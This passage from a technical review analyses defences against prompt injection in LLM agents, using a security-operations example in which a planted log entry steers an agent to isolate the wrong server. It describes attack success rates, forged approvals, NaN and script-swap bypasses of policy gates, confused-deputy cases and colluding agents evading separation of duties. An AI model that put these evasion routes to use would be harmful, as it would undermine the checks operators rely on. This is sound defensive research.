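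PFI also raises an alert when the trusted agent uses a hidden value in a privileged tool call or in its final answer. These alerts cover false data as well as planted instructions. Kim and colleagues tested the two separately by adding attacks to AgentDojo that contained false information or malicious links but no instructions to the agent. These attacks affected 38 percent of tasks for an undefended agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 12 percent for planted instructions. With GPT-4o, planted instructions were more effective, affecting 73 percent of tasks compared with 45 percent for false data.

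Neither type of attack succeeded against PFI. In the main comparison on AgentDojo, PFI completed 62 percent of tasks without falling to an attack, compared with 12 percent for the undefended agent. The undefended agent completed 81 percent when successful attacks are ignored, so PFI did lose some usefulness. Most of the failures that Kim and colleagues examined happened because the planner mishandled its labels.

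The result of zero successful attacks depends on how Kim and colleagues scored the alerts. They counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI alerted the user, because the user might refuse. No real users took part, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may approve requests without understanding them or for convenience.

PFI averaged 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked about every tool call. Kim and colleagues report no false positives, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged use, even if the data is harmless. A SOC would normally call an alert about harmless activity a false alarm. Under PFI's default rules, every finding that quoted or summarised WEB-7's log would raise an alert.

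An analyst who approves the text must decide whether to trust it, just as the model would. If the screen shows that a note about an authorised test came from the user-name field of a login log, a careful analyst would reject it. A claim inside an ordinary-looking error message is harder to judge, especially for an analyst who has already approved dozens of genuine messages that day.

### Why OpenSSH's boundary is stronger

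Like OpenSSH, these designs restrict what can cross the boundary. But OpenSSH's monitor bases its decisions on its own records, while the privileged planner in a two-model design relies on the exposed model's answers to its queries. The planner cannot check those answers unless the designer gives it another source.

The two privileged components also use messages differently. OpenSSH's monitor only compares a submitted user name with stored ones, but the Safe Agent in *Twin Agent* interprets a hint to choose its next action. A short, well-formed hint that contains no instruction can still change the plan, because hints are meant to inform the plan. Even a yes-or-no answer in FIDES is useful only because the planner's next action depends on it.

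A designer can make this boundary more like OpenSSH's by limiting which questions the quarantined model answers. The planner should check for logins to WEB-7 in the field where the server records them. Accepting the quarantined model's answer instead would repeat the 2015 flaw, in which OpenSSH's monitor let the child process replace a user name the monitor had already checked. No field records what an error message means, so the planner can use the quarantined model's interpretation to decide where to search next, and base its conclusion on evidence from other sources.

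### Free to search, unable to act

The travel tasks in the FIDES experiment suggest another way to handle adaptive investigations. The agent with policies but no hidden text completed 73 percent of the travel tasks, about as many as the undefended agent. Tracking labels had little effect on completion because many of these tasks used tools that the policies allowed even after the agent had read untrusted text, provided that no private data leaked.

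Most steps in an investigation, such as searching a log or listing a host's processes, don't change any system. A SOC could therefore let the investigation agent read all the telemetry and choose each search freely, since the agent can't isolate a host. PFI similarly lets its untrusted agent have its own tools if they give no access to private data or important operations. The planted user name could still waste the agent's time or steer it away from the intruder, but the agent could follow an intruder from server to server without a plan that anticipated each step.

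Searches that leave the company need more care. If the agent can look up any domain name with an outside service, a planted instruction could get it to put a password from the logs into a name under the attacker's domain and look that name up. The second kind of label in FIDES records who may read each value, so a policy can refuse to send confidential values outside. The label doesn't cover everything an observer might infer from the order of the agent's requests.

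The finding is still untrusted when the investigation ends and the response agent has to handle it. If it arrives as plain text without its label, the attacker's claim about DC-1 looks like the SOC's own conclusion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems with several agents. Protecting each agent individually reduced the number of completed tasks substantially, and extending the protection to the whole system generally caused a smaller further loss.

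With the label attached, a strict policy like Rajani and colleagues' rule would block every host isolation based on the login log. The SOC therefore has to specify which actions an untrusted finding may trigger, and on which hosts.

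## Checking every tool call against fixed policy

A list of the actions that an untrusted finding may trigger protects the system only if each tool call is checked against the list before it runs. The response agent can't reliably do this check itself, because text that misleads it about DC-1 can also mislead it about what the list allows. Conventional code has to do the check, and several widely used agent frameworks don't include such code by default.

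### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two controls that developers tend to confuse. Tool exposure determines which tools a model can call. Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call may run with the argument values the model supplied.

Suppose the response agent has a tool called `isolate_host` that takes a host name. Before running a call, a framework typically checks the arguments against a schema, which specifies their types. The host name "DC-1" is a string, so a call containing it passes. If no other code checks the call, the model has in effect authorised the action as well as chosen it.

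*ToolFence* (2026) explains why such calls are hard to stop. Suppose a user wants a chat summarised, and a planted message gets the assistant to search a cloud drive. A defence can block the search because the summary doesn't require that tool. But an attack that alters the details of a payment uses the same tool as the genuine task, and only the arguments are harmful. Getting an agent to isolate DC-1 instead of WEB-7 is an attack of this kind.

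Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, of LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All of them limit which tools a model can use, but by default none checks the argument values against a policy and refuses calls that violate it. LangChain looks up the tool that the model named, usually checks the shape of the input, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit has a list of allowed actions and works with keys with restricted permissions, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

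To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output containing an instruction to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and the framework made the change in a mock payment system. The audit describes default behavior, to which developers can add checks, and reports no vulnerability in a live product. It doesn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may check more than the public code does.

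*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by different methods. It found that the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in limits on what a hijacked agent could do with its tools, and that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, had partial ones. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the protocol's authorization rules. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product that supplies the missing limits, but their finding on LangGraph agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's.

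The missing check matters most for the inexpensive models a SOC might choose to handle many alerts. In a separate test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 low-cost models attempted the action in 60.3 percent of trials on average, compared with 18.9 percent for the 15 flagship models, though some models in each group had much higher rates.

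### ScopeGate's five stages

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, sits between the model and its tools. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and some trusted information about the session, and it allows or denies the call without consulting a model. It applies these checks in order:

1. **Tool scope.** ScopeGate denies the call if the policy doesn't list the tool.
2. **Permitted values.** Each argument that the policy restricts must have a value on a fixed list, such as the merchant's verified account.
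3. **Amount ceiling.** A payment or refund must be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
4. **Replay key.** For operations that need one, the application must supply an identifier for this one intended operation, so that the payment service can recognise a repeat.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed every earlier stage, and it treats any error as a denial.

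The payout change that LangChain had executed failed at the second stage because the attacker's account wasn't on the list. CaMeL would have checked where the account number came from, but ScopeGate checks only whether it is on the list.

The published algorithm restricts only the arguments the operator has listed, so a policy that names the permitted hosts for `isolate_host` but omits its comment field allows any comment, and another agent may read that comment later. The ceiling applies to each payment separately, so several payments together could exceed it. ScopeGate checks only that a replay key is present, so the service behind the tool must record which keys it has received.

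Mellafe Zuvic adds a strict rule that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. The rule covers policies that a model drafts in advance and values that the software refreshes during a session. Without it, the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the list that the call has to match. A SOC could break this rule without noticing. For example, if a model tags the servers in the company's inventory as critical or routine, and the policy permits isolating any routine server, the model's tags are part of the policy.

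Not all commercial and experimental systems follow this rule. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that checks each tool call outside the agent's code. Administrators can write policies in ordinary language, and the service converts them to Cedar, a formal policy language. If a model does the conversion, this breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule. This is less dangerous than basing a policy on a log, because the administrator's sentence doesn't come from an attacker, but somebody should still read the converted policy before using it.

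*MetaPermit* (2026) departs further from the rule. A model describes each proposed call by choosing from fixed sets of values for properties such as how risky the action is and whether the user's request justifies the arguments. Fixed rules then allow or deny the call based on that description. *MetaPermit* argues that this makes injection harder than when a model simply answers "allow", because the injected text must produce a whole combination of values that satisfies a rule. But if one model chooses all the values after reading the same text, they are not independent, and a convincing story that DC-1 is compromised could change several at once.

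### Tests of ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic wrote 48 unauthorised calls to try to get past ScopeGate, using tricks such as invisible characters, lookalike letters, wrong data types and altered tool names. The current version denied all 48. In another test, a GLM-5.2 model played an attacker that was given the reason for each denial and tried again. Of its 40 attempts, 29 were unauthorised calls, nine were malformed and two were harmless. ScopeGate denied all 29 and allowed the two harmless ones. In a separate test, it denied none of ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show how often it would obstruct real work.

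An earlier prototype failed one of the 48 tests because it accepted an amount of NaN ("not a number"), a special value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Any comparison of size with NaN is false, so the prototype's check didn't identify the amount as above the ceiling. The current version accepts an amount only if it is a finite number within the range, which excludes NaN.

Mellafe Zuvic warns that the zeros apply only to these tests and this attacker. The 0 of 29 result is also a weak basis for estimating a failure rate, because ScopeGate is deterministic. It gives the same answer every time it receives the same call, policy and session information, so an attacker who finds another value like NaN could use it repeatedly. But a programmer can fix such an error completely, as with the parser bugs in older software.

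### DC-1 outside the permitted set

Suppose a SOC puts a check like ScopeGate in front of the response agent for the WEB-7 case. The policy lists one tool, `isolate_host`, and one permitted host, WEB-7. The table shows what happens to different calls:

| Proposed call | Actual situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disable an administrator's account | Any | Denied, tool not listed |
| Isolate DC-1 | DC-1 is healthy | Denied, host not permitted |
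| Isolate DC-1 | An intruder controls DC-1 | Denied, host not permitted |
| Isolate WEB-7, no replay key | Any | Denied, key missing |
| Isolate WEB-7, with key | WEB-7 is healthy | Allowed |
| Isolate WEB-7, with key | An intruder controls WEB-7 | Allowed |

This policy protects DC-1 whatever the planted user name contains, as the case system's reference to WEB-7 does, but it can't determine whether isolating WEB-7 is right. ScopeGate receives the same call, session information and policy in the last two rows, so it gives the same result. To distinguish the two cases, it would need a fact about WEB-7 that the attacker can't influence. OpenSSH's monitor has such a fact when it checks passwords.

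A SOC that never lets its agent isolate DC-1 gives up a fast response on a machine that serious attackers often want. Microsoft lets customers exclude machines from its automatic attack disruption, which acts against attacks in progress, but advises against it because exclusions can make the protection less effective against sophisticated attacks. According to Microsoft, intruders compromise a high-value asset, such as a domain controller, in more than 78 percent of attacks that people direct by hand.

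A more flexible policy could depend on the case. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists task scope and time limits among the conditions that a check should consider. For example, DC-1 might be off limits in WEB-7's case until an analyst confirms that the intruder moved there, and then permitted for one hour. *ToolFence* similarly requests a grant when a task turns out to need a tool that the original plan omitted, then enforces limits on the tool's arguments at every use. Under Mellafe Zuvic's rule, the policy can't change during a conversation, so the SOC would have to start a new session with DC-1 on the permitted list. The new session should not receive the old one's unverified conclusions as facts.

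Even a correct check depends on accurate data. *Agenra* (2026), a system with a formally verified core for such checks, gives the example of a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor follows its rule. If the company's inventory listed DC-1's identifier under the name WEB-7, a call to isolate WEB-7 would pass the check and cut off the domain controller. *Agenra* also can't enforce a requirement that the operator forgot to write down.

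In *Agenra*, an allowed call counts against its quota even if the tool then fails. If the policy allows one host isolation per case, and the request to isolate WEB-7 fails because of a network fault, the agent can't try again. The SOC would need to let an analyst restore the quota, since the attacker may have caused the fault.

As with the reference to WEB-7, the protection depends on the agent having no other route to the tool. AWS places its policy service in a gateway that blocks everything by default once a customer attaches a policy, but the service checks only tool traffic that passes through the gateway. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only below $500. A similar rule can limit who isolates which host. The policy can check the refund amount because the request includes it, but a request to isolate WEB-7 doesn't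 include the host's health.

### Signed approvals between agents

When several agents share a task, the one that acts often relies on another's approval. A planted message can imitate a written approval more easily than a signed token, which contains details such as the task and permitted scope, and a signature computed from a secret key. The receiving software repeats the computation to confirm that someone with the key issued the token and nobody has altered it. A random number that works only once prevents reuse.

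*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested such tokens in a chain of four agents. A Supervisor, which uses no model, passes each task to a Researcher that collects information, a Validator that approves or rejects the action, and an Executor that carries it out on a database of email records. Before acting, the Executor verifies the token and separately checks the action against a policy. The test covered 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, each run three times.

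The strongest attack replaced the Validator with a program that approved everything and held the signing key. The Executor carried out every unsafe task without the token and policy checks, but none with both checks in place, even though the Validator was still compromised in every trial.

The researchers then switched off each check in turn. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action, while the token alone stopped none, since an attacker with the key can sign anything. In their words, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". This comparison used a single run and doesn't show how tokens perform against an attacker without the key, who couldn't produce a valid signature.

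The main policy came from the same labels that the researchers used for scoring, so the result of zero unsafe actions shows only that the Executor obeyed its policy. To address this, Safin and colleagues wrote a second policy that listed permitted actions and resources without using the labels, and it also stopped every unsafe action. But the same group wrote the tasks and both policies. The second policy also agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, and a SOC has no such labels for WEB-7.

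The paper's other attack planted a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. The Validator never approved an unsafe task because of it, but wrongly rejected 49.1 percent of the safe ones. Adding a model call to remove forged approvals reduced this to 7.4 percent. The forged text was conspicuous, so subtler text might get past this filter. The result also suggests that an attacker could stay on WEB-7 by planting an obviously forged approval for isolating the server, which could lead a cautious validator to reject the genuine request.

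Dantuluri and Sundi used signed tokens to limit how much authority one agent can pass to another. A person's original grant of authority becomes a token, and whenever an agent delegates part of the task, a central program called a broker issues a new one. The new token can cover less than the old one but never more, expires soon, and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker also checks every tool call.

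In 2,000 simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subordinate agent could carry out 1.5 actions on average. When every agent shared one unrestricted credential, the compromised agent could carry out all 8,100. The researchers acknowledge that the size of this difference depends on how many actions they included in the simulation. An attacker can still misuse the remaining 1.5 actions, which the agent needs for its task.

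### Proposing, approving and executing

Organisations have long prevented fraud by requiring different people to request and approve a payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this principle to an agent that works with files and commands on a Windows computer. A planner proposes actions, a policy gate decides on them, an executor runs the approved ones, and an auditor reviews the records afterwards. The gate follows 17 fixed rules and uses no model.

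Jing tested eight configurations on 313 cases, and the table shows four of those configurations. Attack success is the percentage of disguised dangerous commands, out of 117, that the system permitted. The last column gives the percentage of legitimate tasks, out of 54, that it refused.

| Configuration | Attack success | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3 | 0 |
| Gate that matches text in commands | 43.6 | 0 |
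| All four roles | 30.8 | 0 |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7 | 11.1 |

The sandbox therefore accounts for the entire reduction from 30.8 to 7.7 percent. It stopped attacks that disguised a file's location in ways the gate didn't recognise. A response agent whose only tool is `isolate_host` would gain little from such a sandbox, because isolating a host sends a request to another service and doesn't write to local files.

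The sandbox also caused all the refusals of legitimate tasks. It blocked work in a temporary folder that the gate allowed. Jing's first count was 11 refusals, or 20.4 percent, but five were errors in the sandbox simulation, which leaves six. With only 54 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 22 percent. In a SOC, a similar mismatch might appear only during an intrusion, when the policy allows isolating WEB-7 but the isolation service rejects the request.

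The 7.7 percent figure comes from the same simulation. Jing ran 94 of the commands in a real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave usable results, five (7.6 percent) had an effect. The two rates agree partly by coincidence, since none of those five were among the commands predicted to succeed in the simulation. One of the five deleted a file on another disk volume, where the sandbox blocked writing but not deletion.

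Testing also revealed four defects that reviews of the design had missed. In the first version, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run. An agent could obtain approval for a harmless script, replace the script and run the replacement. In two of seven such tests, the replacement deleted a decoy file. Jing fixed this by attaching each approval to a digest of the file's contents, and by letting each approval work only once, because another defect had allowed reuse. A SOC could similarly attach an approval to WEB-7's identifier rather than to "the host in this case", so that nobody can substitute another host between approval and execution.

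A third defect made the system look safer than it was. A programming error caused two kinds of request to fail every time, and the gate treated each failure as a denial. A test that counts only blocked attacks would have given the system a better score because of this error. If the same error affected isolation requests in a SOC, the check would get a perfect score against attackers who want an outage, but it would also prevent the SOC from isolating real intruders.

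The remaining defect was in the log, which lost 31 percent of its entries when eight processes wrote to it at once, until Jing added a lock that made them take turns. A SOC that runs many agents at the same time would need to test for this, because its analysts rely on the log to reconstruct what an agent did.

Jing's separation assumes that the planner can't influence the gate. It doesn't cover colluding agents, which can get around separation of duties by routing approvals through each other, according to an industry analysis that Jing cites. Planted text could have a similar effect without collusion if the agent that proposes an action and the agent that approves it both rely on the same log.

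### Parallax and the permitted request

Fokou (2026) makes a stronger claim for this kind of design in *PARALLAX*: "exploitation of the reasoning process cannot yield execution capability". Parallax is modeled on OpenSSH. The agent runs in a process that can't open files or run commands, and can use the network only to reach its language model and a trusted engine. The engine checks the agent's proposed actions and carries out those that pass. It applies fixed rules first. Actions that the rules don't settle go to software that looks for known attack patterns, then, if necessary, to a separate language model, and finally to a person.

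Fokou tested the boundary by assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent and sending 280 harmful actions directly to the validator. With the default settings, the validator blocked 277 of them and none of the 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. These results are probably optimistic, because Fokou had already used earlier tests to find and close gaps in the rules.

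The three attacks that passed deleted a file in a temporary folder, sent data to a plausible web address, and listed the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords. The validating model classified all three actions as acceptable. The claim is true in the narrow sense that the agent's process ran none of these actions itself. But the engine used its own authority to run them at the attacker's request, which makes it a confused deputy. Fokou also writes that a fully compromised agent can't cause any harmful effect on the host, but these three cases contradict that.

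Fokou attributes the three errors to a deliberate choice to show the validating model only the type and content of an action, not the task or the conversation. This gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the model, but it also prevents the model from recognising an action that is harmful only in context. Isolating WEB-7 is such an action, so a validator that sees only "isolate WEB-7" has no basis for a decision. If the SOC also gives it the finding, the validator receives the attacker's claims along with the evidence and can be misled in the same way as the agent it supervises.

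Parallax excludes some harms from its scope, including false text from the agent and attempts to persuade a user to do something harmful. Both matter in a SOC, where a corrupted finding can lead an analyst to close the alert on WEB-7 even if the agent makes no tool call.

As a last safeguard, Parallax saves a copy of anything it is about to overwrite or delete, so that a user can reverse a mistake. Fokou acknowledges that this doesn't work for effects outside the system, such as an email that someone has already received. An analyst can reverse the isolation of DC-1 with one command, but the staff who couldn't log in have still lost working time. Reopening a wrongly closed alert is just as easy, but somebody has to discover the mistake first, and by then the intruder may have copied whatever was on WEB-7.
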